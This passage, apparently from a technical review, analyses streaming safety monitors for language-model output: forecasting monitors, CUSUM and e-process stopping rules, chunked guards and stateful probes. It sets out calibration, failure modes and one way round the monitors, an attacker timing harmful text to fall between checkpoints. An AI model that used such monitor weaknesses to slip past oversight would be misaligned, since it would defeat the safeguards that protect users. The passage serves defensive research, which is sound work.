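Labelling can take much less computation than the full procedure. When the researchers sampled continuations at only about every eighth token, the average F1 was still 81.9. Developers can also reuse the targets for monitors that split text into tokens differently, because the targets are tied to stretches of text rather than to one model's token positions. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on reused targets reached an F1 of 81.3.

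### Asking for a second opinion on the future

*FreoStream*, from June 2026, handles prediction in a separate step. A small version of Qwen's token-by-token monitor scores each token, and a flag starts a verifier instead of ending the answer. The verifier is the same model with additional trained weights. It writes a summary of what will probably come next, reasons about the prefix and the summary together, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if the monitor and the verifier both give an "unsafe" verdict.

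The researchers tested the system on answers from GPT-4o. They also retrained the token-by-token monitor to resist jailbreaks better, and separate runs show what each change contributed:

| System | Harmless answers blocked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Original monitor with verifier | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Retrained monitor alone | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| Retrained monitor with verifier | 7.2% | 12.5% |

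The verifier removes about three quarters of the false alarms and lets through almost no additional attacks. The harmless answers come from four collections built to provoke over-refusal, so false alarm rates in ordinary conversation would be far lower. One collection is related to the training data, but the average rate on the other three still fell from 21% to 6%, so familiarity with the test material does not explain the improvement. The high rate before verification shows that onset labels alone do not stop a small monitor from reacting to sensitive vocabulary.

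The verifier works in parallel while the protected model keeps writing, which saves time but may expose the user to harmful text. If the verifier wrote 150 tokens at twice the speed of the protected model, the user would see another 75 tokens before a stop. The paper reports total running time, which does not measure this exposure. By then, a verifier could read those 75 tokens instead of guessing what the model would write.

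### Prediction combined with a moving average

*AERIC* (2026) describes an activation probe that both predicts and smooths. Its target is harm that no single word gives away, such as bad advice in a friendly tone. At each token the probe computes three linear scores from the generating model's activations:

- A hazard score f, trained to be high at the onset of harm and at the 16 tokens before it.
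- A support score c, trained to be high when the answer is safe and supportive or calms a situation down.
- A residual score r, trained on pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, which measures how far the text has moved in a harmful direction from that prompt.

The probe combines them into one score:

gₜ = fₜ − α · cₜ + β · rₜ

The constants α and β set the influence of the second and third scores. An exponential moving average with a weight of 0.3 then smooths the result. Prediction offsets the delay that smoothing causes. In the simplified monitor used earlier, harmless tokens have a logit of −3, risky ones have a logit of 3, and the threshold is 0. There, the average crosses the threshold at the second risky token. If the hazard score rose a full 16 tokens before the onset, smoothing would shorten that lead by only one token.

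The main results are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On DiaSafety, a dataset of conversations in which the harm depends on context, the probe reached 0.714 and Qwen's 4-billion-parameter monitor reached 0.683. On a dataset of harmful advice, the probe reached 0.858 and the monitor 0.822. The margins of error overlap on both datasets.

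The hazard score alone accounts for most of the probe's improvement over the guessing level of 0.5 on DiaSafety and about half of it on harmful advice. With only that score, the probe reached 0.684 on DiaSafety and 0.687 on harmful advice. Adding the support score, which lets the monitor lower its score again, raised the DiaSafety result only to 0.699 but the harmful advice result to 0.843. *AERIC* attributes the larger gain to the firm but harmless guidance in the advice dataset, which is easily mistaken for harm.

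Varying the moving average's weight between 0.1 and 0.7 changed the area by at most 0.01 on either dataset. However, the researchers computed the area from the average at the end of each answer, so the test does not show how the weight affects false alarms or delay during an answer.

In a second experiment, on early stopping, Qwen3-8B answered 320 harmful requests under an instruction not to refuse. The probe stopped 64.4% of the answers within 64 tokens, and Qwen's monitor stopped 10.6%. The two rates are not directly comparable because the probe's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of harmless answers in a calibration set, while Qwen's monitor ran at its default setting.

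The probe was probably reacting mostly to the request, because it made 184 of its 206 stops within the first eight tokens, when very few answers can contain anything harmful. Nobody labelled the answers, and none of the three other guards in the test stopped more than 22% of them. Either those guards missed most of the harm, or the probe stopped many answers that would have been harmless. *AERIC* presents the experiment as a measure of how much text the probe withholds, and cautions against reading it as evidence of accurate classification.

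### Whether stopping before the onset is a success

A monitor that stops a harmful answer before the harm begins has protected the user completely, but it has also acted on text that contained nothing harmful. The five studies score such a stop differently:

| Study | What it measures | A stop before the onset counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Whether the first flag falls in the first harmful sentence | Outside the exact hits |
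| Fang and colleagues | Position of the first alarm relative to the first harmful token | Premature |
| Kavumba and colleagues | Whether the first alarm comes by the end of the first harmful sentence | On time |
| *AERIC* | Share of answers stopped and tokens withheld | A success, and a larger one the earlier it comes |
| *FreoStream* | Whether an attack succeeds or a harmless answer is blocked | A success in an attack |

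Each group's choice favours its own method. A forecasting monitor scores better when every early alarm counts as on time than when early alarms count as premature. Kavumba and colleagues defend their limit by arguing that a harmful sentence usually begins with neutral words, so its first word is not the true onset. But their measure has no lower limit, so stopping all 813 answers at the first word would count as 100% on time. This makes their separate test on harmless answers essential.

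The same 813 answers provide little evidence for settling the dispute. The first sentence is the harmful one in 91% of them, so only about 73 have a sentence before the harmful one where a monitor could stop too soon.

Which view is right depends on what waiting would cost. Let p be the probability that the answer will turn harmful, f the cost of interrupting a harmless answer, and h the cost of the harm that gets through if the operator waits for clear evidence. Stopping now is better if

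p · h > (1 − p) · f

or p > f / (f + h). For a long recipe, the few words that appear before a later stop may do little damage. If h is a tenth of f, the operator should wait until p exceeds 0.91. A stolen password is useful as soon as it is on the screen. If h is nine times f, stopping at p = 0.1 is already justified. The value of h also has to include the chance that the monitor never recognises the harm, so a monitor with many misses gives the operator a reason to act earlier.

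To apply this rule, a developer needs a reliable estimate of p for the model and users in question. None of the five studies appears to report how often an answer that was stopped before the onset of harm would have ended harmlessly. A developer could measure this by having the protected model continue each stopped answer several times and judging the results. StreamGuard uses the same sampling to produce its training targets.

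## Statistical tests that add up evidence over time

Onset labels and forecasts improve the token scores, but a monitor still needs a rule for when the scores amount to enough evidence. Developers chose the windows, weights and flag counts described earlier largely by trial and error. Statisticians have studied this decision problem since the 1950s under the name of quickest change detection. Factory inspectors, for example, wanted to notice quickly when a machine had gone out of adjustment without halting production at every odd measurement.

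For an output monitor, the theory assumes that an answer starts out harmless and that its scores may begin to follow a different pattern at some unknown token, called the onset. The aim is to detect the onset as quickly as possible for a given limit on false alarms. The theory usually states this limit as the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms, so the chance of a false alarm in a single answer still grows with its length.

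### The CUSUM rule

E. S. Page published the best-known solution in 1954. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps one running total per answer:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The total starts at 0. Each new token adds its logit zₜ minus a constant k, called the reference value, and any total below zero becomes zero. The monitor stops the answer when the total reaches an alarm level h. With k = 0 and h = 5, the rule gives the following totals for the harmless series A and the harmful series B:

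| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, logit | −3 | −3 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| A, CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, plain sum | −3 | −6 | −8 | −4 | −6 | −9 | −12 | −15 | −18 | −21 |
| B, logit | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| B, plain sum | −3 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

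A's total peaks at 4 and falls back to zero over the next two tokens, so the answer continues. B's total reaches 6 at token 6, and the monitor stops the answer there.

A plain sum would not stop B until token 9, because the two harmless tokens at the start leave it at −5. A longer harmless opening would delay it further. After 200 harmless tokens with a logit of −3, a plain sum stands at −600, and it would take 303 harmful tokens with a logit of 2 to raise it to 5. CUSUM would need only three, because its reset to zero keeps the earlier harmless text from offsetting later harm.

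The reset also means that the total equals the largest sum over any stretch of text that ends at the current token, or zero if every such sum is negative. CUSUM therefore works like a window whose length adapts to the evidence. Strong evidence can trigger it within two or three tokens, and weak evidence can build up over 50. The last reset also gives an estimate of where the harmful part starts. B's total was last at zero at token 2, which correctly puts the start at token 3. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this property to locate where an attack string begins in a user's prompt.

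An operator has to set k between the average logits of harmless and harmful text, so that the total tends to fall on harmless text and rise on harmful text. The textbook choice is the midpoint. In the example, harmless tokens typically have a logit of −3 and B's harmful tokens average 1.6, so the midpoint is −0.7. With this k, the rule stops B one token sooner, at token 5, and A still passes with a peak of 4.7. With k = 1, B would run until token 10.

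CUSUM does not limit how much a single token can add. If "bomb" had a logit of 5 instead of 4, that word alone would stop series A. An operator can prevent this by capping the logits. With a cap of 3, A's total would peak at 3 however high the score at "bomb", and an alarm level of 4 would stop series B at token 5.

CUSUM is guaranteed to have the shortest possible delay only if zₜ is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the new observation is in harmful text than in harmless text. A monitor's logit instead depends on the whole prefix. If one risky sentence keeps the logit at 1 for the next 20 tokens, CUSUM adds 20 to the total, although the evidence appeared only once. The rule can still work well in practice, but the operator has to find k and h by testing.

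### Evidence that stays valid at every check

Checking a test repeatedly usually raises its error rate. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that avoids this problem, so a monitor can check it after every token. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) defines it as a quantity that never falls below zero and whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, no matter when the tester stops. An output monitor tests the hypothesis that the answer is harmless.

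A betting game makes this easier to follow. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless tokens and 30% of harmful ones. A gambler who suspects harm starts with 1 unit and bets everything on each token. A flag multiplies the money by 0.30/0.01 = 30, and a token without a flag multiplies it by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. In harmless text the average multiplier is

0.01 · 30 + 0.99 · 0.71 ≈ 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain. Growing very rich is then unlikely, and an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 puts a number on it:

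P(money ever reaches 1/α | harmless) ≤ α

To limit false alarms to 1%, the monitor stops the answer when the gambler has 100 units. One flag at the start brings the total to 30, and a second immediately after it brings the total to 900. Each token without a flag shrinks the total, so if more than six of them separate the two flags, the total stays below 100 and the answer continues.

Unlike the counting rule Delay-k or CUSUM, this rule keeps the same limit for answers of any length. But like the plain sum, it is slower to stop an answer that turns harmful after a long harmless stretch. After 20 unflagged harmless tokens, the gambler has about 0.001 units left, and stopping the answer takes four flags in a row instead of two. After 200 such tokens, it takes 22.

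Topping the gambler up to 1 unit whenever the total falls below that would solve this, and on a logarithmic scale the rule becomes CUSUM. But Ville's guarantee no longer holds once money is added. *E-detectors* (2022) offers a formal solution. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that an e-detector runs a separate e-process for each possible onset, as if a new gambler joined at every token, and combines them. It guarantees a minimum average number of harmless tokens between false alarms. This is weaker than a fixed limit on the chance of a false alarm per answer, because that chance is again higher for long answers.

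### Why dependent scores weaken the guarantee

The game is fair only if each bet is fair given everything that came before, so a correct average over all harmless text isn't enough. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which uses e-processes to decide when a model has reasoned long enough, states explicitly that the average new piece of evidence, given all earlier ones, must not be positive.

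Suppose the monitor still flags 1% of harmless tokens overall, but half of its wrong flags are immediately followed by another, as might happen within a long chemical name. The average multiplier for the token after a flag is then about 15 instead of 1, and the rule stops about 4% of harmless answers instead of at most 1%. The rule would be even more likely to stop a toxicology lecture, because the monitor may flag far more than 1% of the lecture's tokens throughout, which would put the average multiplier above 1 for nearly every token.

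Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, measured such a gap. They monitored a small language model while it solved school mathematics problems, so their alarms concerned failed reasoning and not harm. Their score combined the model's uncertainty with a measure of repetition. At each token the detector added

ln(1 + λ · (aₜ − μ))

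to a CUSUM total, where aₜ is the score, μ is its normal level and λ is the size of the bet. With a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%, the detector flagged about 20% of healthy answers.

Ettifouri and colleagues give two reasons. First, they set μ from the pooled scores of healthy answers, which does not ensure fair bets after every possible prefix. Second, because the total is reset to zero, it is no longer an e-process. The experiment does not separate the two effects, and it used only 100 problems, but it shows that the alarm rate depends heavily on μ. In an earlier run with μ set to 0.15, below the healthy average of 0.23, the detector raised an alarm on 93–95% of all answers. Raising μ to 0.41 brought the false-alarm rate down to 20%.

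Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, handle dependence differently. They monitor AI agents, language models that work through a task in steps, and try to detect early that the final result will be wrong. Instead of multiplying separate bets, they estimate from the whole history of scores how much more probable that history is in failed tasks than in successful ones. Applied to harm, the ratio would be

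Mₜ = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − π) / π]

where p is the probability that the answer is harmful given all scores so far, and π is the share of harmful answers overall. If p is exactly right, Mₜ is an e-process however strongly the scores depend on one another.

By this formula, the single-token rule would already be a valid sequential test if a monitor's newest score were the true probability of harm given the prefix. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a false-alarm limit of 0.1% requires Mₜ to reach 1,000, which corresponds to a score of 0.5, and a limit of 1% requires Mₜ to reach 100, which corresponds to a score of 0.09. CUSUM and its relatives are useful to the extent that real scores differ from the true probabilities.

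In practice a developer has to estimate p, and Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier for each step. Estimation errors can push false alarms above the limit again. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tested the method on mathematical answers from a Mistral model, and the version that stops at 1/α exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. Monitoring a 1,000-token answer at every token would also require 1,000 classifiers, and few training answers would be long enough to train the last ones.

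### Calibrating one threshold by risk control

An operator can also set the threshold on complete harmless answers, as De Negri and colleagues do, and add a formal guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* does this with a method called conformal risk control. It keeps the single-token rule, and the operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

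where n is the number of harmless answers in the sample and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may stop at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 answers, no threshold meets the condition. The added 1 allows for the fact that a limited sample may look slightly better than the traffic to come.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average across the samples an operator might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too sensitive. A stricter version also limits that risk. In the form Sadhuka and colleagues use, an operator who wants to be 95% sure of keeping the false-alarm rate below 1% needs at least 299 answers, and may accept only four false alarms in a sample of 1,000.

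Like De Negri and colleagues' threshold, both versions tolerate any dependence between token scores but hold only for traffic that resembles the sample.

The same procedure works for any running quantity. Sadhuka and colleagues prove this for their version, and an operator could calibrate a CUSUM total or a moving average the same way. These stopping rules can all guarantee the same limit on false alarms, so the choice between them depends on how much harm each one catches at that limit, and how soon.

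### One threshold against sequential tests

In July 2026, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared a single calibrated threshold with the sequential tests from *E-valuator*, using the same scores for both. It tested them on two collections of harmful output, FineHarm and Anthropic's red-teaming data. In the red-teaming data, people tried over several turns to make a model misbehave and then rated their own success.

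| | FineHarm | Red-team conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor checks after each | token | turn |
| Source of the scores | Streaming Content Monitor, trained on FineHarm | Llama Guard, a general guard model |
| Share of harmful cases caught | close to 100% | below 80% |
| Rule that caught the most | single threshold | sequential test |
| Rule that raised the alarm earlier | single threshold | single threshold |

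All the rules stayed within their false-alarm limits on both datasets. Their ranking by harm caught differed between the datasets, but the gap between datasets is more striking than the gap between rules. The researchers attribute the dataset gap to the monitors' scores, since one monitor had been trained on this task and the other had not.

The result weakens the case for elaborate tests, but it doesn't settle whether accumulation helps in general. The study did not include CUSUM, a moving average or a count of flags. On FineHarm, the single threshold already caught nearly everything, so a better rule could add little. For mathematical answers, the researchers list false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%. A single threshold might do worse at the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues required of their probe, because rare spikes would then determine where the threshold is set.

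The study measures delay as the share of an answer that the monitor has processed before a correct alarm, so De Negri and colleagues' objection to such figures applies to its finding of earlier alarms too. The average also leaves out harmful answers that a rule never stops, so a rule that catches additional, harder cases late in the text will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the rest.

Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests. On questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, they allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful tasks. Their sequential test caught 78% of failures, while a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught 36%. However, the sequential test also had a false-alarm rate of 31%, against 12% for the threshold, so part of its lead comes from flagging tasks more readily. The threshold may have stayed so far below the 40%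 limit because the raw score was too coarse. A language model produced the score by writing a probability after each step, and if many answers share the same round number, no threshold can separate them.

The two groups also disagree about speed on the same collection of mathematics problems, MATH. Sadhuka and colleagues' test needed 5.5 steps on average to detect a failure, and every alternative needed at least 6.8. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, the single threshold was faster. The groups used different language models and scoring models, so the better rule may depend on the score. Sequential tests may help most with scores that are coarse or not made for the task, which would fit both sets of results, but neither group tested this directly.

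### CUSUM across the turns of a conversation

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages that look innocent one by one. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to such attacks, with one score per turn instead of one per token. Before the model answers, a small network estimates the risk from the model's activations. The system takes the logit of this estimate, subtracts the average logit in harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total.

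If the total is high but still below the alarm level, the system simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight simulations with the next three user messages drawn from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. If the total rises much further in the attack simulations, the system raises the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues tested the system with and without CUSUM on XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 attacks, together with harmless conversations on the same topics:

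| | With CUSUM | Without CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 7.9% | 13.8% |
| Attacks caught | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Average warning before the model complied | 1.11 turns | 1.49 turns |

CUSUM prevented more than 40% of the false alarms, but the system also missed more attacks and warned later. Raising the threshold without CUSUM would also have reduced false alarms, increased missed attacks and delayed warnings. The researchers would have had to compare both versions at the same false-alarm rate to show that accumulation works better than a higher threshold.

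Their reference value would also cause false alarms in a token-level monitor. Because k equals the harmless average instead of lying above it, the total does not tend to fall in harmless text, and random fluctuations can carry it up to the alarm level. If that level is five times the size of a typical fluctuation, the total reaches it in only a few dozen steps on average. This may hardly matter for the conversations in XGuard-Train, which have about five turns, but many answers have hundreds of tokens.

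### When a better score matters more than a better rule

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, separates the benefit of accumulation from that of a better score. The study concerns hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported statements, and not harm. Its test data, RAGTruth, contains 2,700 answers, and human annotators marked the hallucinated passages in 943 of them. Itkin set every detector to one false alarm per 100 clean tokens and counted the tokens between the start of the first hallucination and the alarm:

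| Detector | Average delay in tokens |
|---|---|
| Linear score, each token alone | 30.8 |
| Nonlinear score, each token alone | 17.9 |
| The same nonlinear score with CUSUM | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network, newest score only | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 |

A recurrent network carries a memory from one token to the next, so its newest score already reflects earlier text. Itkin describes it as a CUSUM that has learned what to add up. The fastest detector's delay is 19.3 tokens shorter than the slowest's. The nonlinear score accounts for 12.9 of those tokens and adding CUSUM to that score accounts for 4.5, while the remaining 1.9 are within the margin of error. When Itkin retrained the detectors five times, accumulation still shortened the delay by 3.4 tokens on average, a modest gain.

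These delays cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught. Itkin reports catch rates for some of the detectors in the table, and they range from 24% to 40%. The recurrent network caught 30% without CUSUM and 24% with it, so part of its apparent gain in speed may come from missing slower cases. If every miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay for the better detectors rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit is also far too loose for a monitor that stops answers. RAGTruth answers have about 120 tokens, so a clean one would contain more than one false alarm on average.

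Accumulating evidence could help more in monitoring for harm than in detecting hallucinations. Hallucinated passages in RAGTruth average about 11 tokens, which leaves little time to collect evidence, while harmful instructions usually run much longer. No comparable breakdown for harm appears to exist.

Classical theory explains why the score has so much influence. For CUSUM with independent scores that follow a bell curve, Itkin's formulas give an approximate delay of

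ln(γ) · σ² / (2m²)

Here γ is the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms, m is half the distance between the average logits of harmless and harmful text, and σ is the typical fluctuation of the logits in harmless text. With average logits of −3 for harmless text and 1 for harmful text, a fluctuation of 3, and one false alarm per 100,000 tokens, the delay is about 13 tokens. Accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens it to about 10 tokens, and halving the fluctuation instead shortens it to about 3.

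As with a single threshold, rescaling the logits alone has no effect. Real delays are longer than the formula predicts when neighbouring scores are strongly correlated. For the recurrent network, the measured delay was 11.5 tokens, compared with predictions of 5.9 from the theory for independent scores and 126 from the theory for correlated scores.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* provides similar evidence from a different experiment, which replaced the scores of a trained checker for mathematical steps with the generating model's own confidence in its tokens, a signal that requires no separate checker. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to around 50%. The drop occurred with both the single threshold and the sequential tests, so adding up evidence did not make up for a weak signal.

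To decide whether to improve the stopping rule or the monitor, an operator can run several stopping rules on the same stored scores, with each rule calibrated to interrupt the same share of harmless answers. If CUSUM catches clearly more harm than the single threshold, the scores contain evidence that the threshold doesn't use, and changing the rule takes almost no effort. If all the rules miss the same harmful answers, the operator needs a better monitor.

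## Judging sentences and keeping a learned memory of the answer

A monitor can also accumulate evidence before it produces a score. It can wait for a complete clause or sentence, or developers can train it to retain information from earlier parts of the answer and weight each part.

### Releasing text in checked chunks

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model that judges an answer at punctuation marks. It works with a release buffer, which holds new text back until the guard has cleared it:

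1. The language model writes its tokens into the buffer until a punctuation mark completes a chunk.
2. The guard reads the user's request and the whole answer up to that mark, and labels the answer so far as safe, uncertain or unsafe.
3. While the guard works, the language model writes the next chunk into the buffer.
4. If the label is "safe", the application displays the checked chunk. If it is "unsafe", the answer ends there. In the strict setting, which the researchers used for their main tests, "uncertain" ends it too.

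They call the chunks sentences, but their splitting program also cuts at commas, so a chunk averages only about ten tokens. The program would cut the sentence behind series A after "Someone hid a bomb there in 1944,". The guard would therefore judge the text after the date has appeared, rather than at "bomb".

The buffer reduces the harm from a slightly late alarm. If the guard flags the first harmful chunk, the user sees none of it. A token-level monitor can also use a buffer. In the test by Zibakhsh and colleagues, the median detection delay at the higher threshold was 17 tokens, so holding back the newest 17 tokens would have hidden the harm in about half of the answers caught.

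Yu and colleagues replayed stored answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, to estimate how much delay the checks add. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so pausing the language model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an average answer. Because the model keeps generating text during the checks, only the last one adds delay, as long as the model generates no more than 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, generating a chunk takes less time than checking it, and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

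These figures measure when the answer ends. The user also has to wait for the first chunk, which takes a quarter of a second to write at 40 tokens per second. The simulation assumes that every check takes the same time, which may not be true on a busy server.

SentGuard checks the same answer 16 times, while a token-level monitor would check it 160 times, but SentGuard reduces computation less than tenfold. A token-level guard needs one step per token, while SentGuard writes up to 64 tokens at every check, giving a verdict and then supporting details. An operator can reduce this computation by ending each check after the verdict.

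### What sentence-level training adds

To train the guard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 partial ones in eight categories of harm. Many of the texts include the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Each harmless answer supplies an early prefix and the full text, both labelled safe. Each harmful answer supplies up to two prefixes from before the first harmful sentence, labelled safe, and up to three from just after it, labelled unsafe, along with the full text. These labels resemble Qwen's onset labels, but they apply to chunks.

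The next table compares SentGuard, which has 4 billion parameters, with Qwen's token-by-token monitor, which has 8 billion. SentGuard's false-alarm rate on StreamSafe is calculated from its average over the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Harm caught within two chunks, SentGuard | Same, Qwen | False alarms, SentGuard | Same, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
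| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

SentGuard's large lead on the StreamSafe benchmark is partly due to training on the same kind of data. On the other four benchmarks, it catches more harm within two chunks (91% on average, against 78%), but its false-alarm rate is hardly lower (8.1% against 8.5%).

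The experiment does not isolate the effect of the larger unit, because the test protocol runs guards, apparently including Qwen's token-by-token monitor, on prefixes that end at a chunk boundary. Qwen's other guard, which was trained on complete answers, provides better evidence. When it judged the same prefixes, it flagged 11.8% of harmless answers on the four outside benchmarks and 45.4% on StreamSafe. So checking only at punctuation marks does not prevent early refusals if the guard has never been trained on unfinished text.

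Training on partial conversations raised the share of harm that SentGuard caught within two chunks from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest. This gain may only reflect a shift in threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that it is more than that because it persists at later prefixes, but a lower threshold would also catch more harm at every prefix, and they do not report false alarms for the version trained only on complete conversations.

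Catching harm within two chunks also doesn't show that the alarm came at the right place. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 83% of harmful answers at the first chunk, when little of the answer existed. Its instructions tell it to judge only the answer, but it also reads the request. StreamSafe marks the first harmful sentence, so the researchers could have counted how many alarms came before it, but they did not report this.

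### Checking at a few points

The checks can also be much further apart. The monitor proposed in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* scores the prefix at a few checkpoints and stops the answer at the first one where the classifier finds harm.

The researchers tested how much text such a monitor needs by training five classifiers on complete answers from seven language models and running them on prefixes of different lengths. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1 and a random one about 0.036, because 3.6% of the answers in the test set are harmful. With the first 30% of each answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-text score.

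The prompt accounts for much of this. Four of the five classifiers reached 55–72% of their full-text result before reading any of the answer. The fifth, a retrained version of Llama Guard 3, gives clearer evidence that the beginning of an answer is informative. Its area was 0.05 with the prompt alone, about 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 at the end. When it read complete answers, it caught about 218 of 249 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 73 of 6,749 harmless ones.

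A working monitor can't place a checkpoint 30% of the way through an answer because the answer's length isn't known until it ends. It would have to check after fixed numbers of tokens. The researchers did not run such a monitor from start to finish, so its false alarms, misses and delay are unknown.

Checking less often gives a harmless answer fewer chances to trigger a false alarm, but leaves more text unchecked between checkpoints. If the checkpoints are 100 tokens apart, a harmful passage that starts just after one of them can run for almost 100 tokens before the next check. A buffer of that length would hide the passage but delay the text by 2.5 seconds at 40 tokens per second. The researchers suggest holding back only the text before the first checkpoint. They also warn that an attacker who knows the schedule could delay the harmful part until after a check.

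### A memory that every token updates

A monitor with a memory can report scores at intervals and still process every token. PGuard, the monitor for text and images mentioned earlier, reads the generating model's activations at three layers and comes in three versions. The stateless version classifies each token's activations separately, but it still gets some context because the generating model computes those activations from the whole prefix. The other two versions keep a memory, called a state.

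The recurrent version stores a list of numbers and updates it at every token:

cₜ = (1 − uₜ) · cₜ₋₁ + uₜ · ĉₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the old state, and ĉₜ is a proposed new one that the monitor computes from the current token and the old state. The weight uₜ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the state moves towards the proposal. The monitor learns to compute uₜ from the text, separately for each number in the list. If uₜ were constant, the update would be an exponential moving average.

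Suppose one of these numbers rises to 0.6 when the answer names a dangerous substance, and the next 20 words are unremarkable, each with a proposal of 0. A constant weight of 0.25 would reduce the number to 0.002. If the monitor has learned to use a weight of 0.01 for such words, the number falls only to 0.49, so the monitor can still connect the substance with a quantity that appears later.

The other version keeps several moving averages of the activations with fixed weights, some covering only recent tokens and others reaching further back. At each token, a learned component called attention compares the current activations with these averages and combines the most relevant ones. Unlike smoothing, this version averages the activations before classifying them, so it could react to a combination of details that would each get a low score alone.

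In both versions, the state after each token depends on the state after the previous one, back to the start of the answer. If the monitor skips a score, it keeps the evidence from earlier tokens but misses a chance to stop the answer. *PGuard* reports scores every ten tokens in its main tests, which removes 90% of the scoring work and delays an alarm by at most nine tokens.

The stateless version can also skip scoring some tokens, but then its classifier never reads them. If it scored only tokens 5 and 10 of series A, it would miss "bomb" at token 4 and let the sentence continue. It could miss a short harmful phrase the same way.

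### How much the memory helps

*PGuard* compares the three versions on eight sets of answers and four generating models. The average F1 scores were:

| Generating model | Stateless | Recurrent | Moving averages with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5 | 84.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5 | 86.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 81.2 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81.9 | 85.7 | 83.9 |

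Memory raised the score in every case, by 2.0 to 6.5 points. A larger monitor doesn't explain the gain, at least for the recurrent version. On Qwen3.5-9B, its weights take up about half as much space as the stateless version's, yet it has the largest gain in the table.

For the two smaller models, the stateless version falsely flagged 6.4–7.1% of harmless answers about sensitive-sounding topics, while the versions with memory flagged 4.2–4.5%. On answers to ordinary requests, the rate fell only from 2.8% to between 2.3% and 2.7%. Memory helped most with the answers that are hardest to tell from harmful ones. All these rates are still far above the one refusal in 1,000 conversations that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for their probe.

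Memory also makes the scores steadier. In one test, about 93% of the answers flagged by the moving-average version had at least 50 consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5, compared with 60–69% for the stateless version. Steady scores suit a stopping rule that requires several flags, but they can still be wrong, since memory can prolong a false alarm as well as a justified one.

On prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, the stateless version for Qwen3.5-9B scored 83.3, higher than the recurrent (78.9) and moving-average (77.3) versions. This result matters less for an output monitor, because the whole prompt is available before the first verdict.

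The extra computation is small. The stateless version reduced the number of tokens generated per second by at most 1.7%, the moving-average version by 2.3% and the recurrent version by 2.9%.

### Learned weights for combining tokens

A probe can also combine all tokens into one result, called pooling, and learn how much each should count. McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways of doing this for conversations with high stakes. Softmax pooling averages the token scores using the softmax weights that Cunningham and colleagues apply to the training loss, so high scores count for more:

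pooled score = Σ wₜ · zₜ

The table gives the pooled scores of the two example series at two temperatures T, with the plain mean and the highest score for comparison:

| Pooling | A (harmless) | B (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.1 | 0.8 |
| Softmax, T = 5 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Highest score | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With T = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, a threshold of 0 separates the two complete texts. With T = 1, the word "bomb" dominates series A, and the harmless text scores higher than the harmful one.

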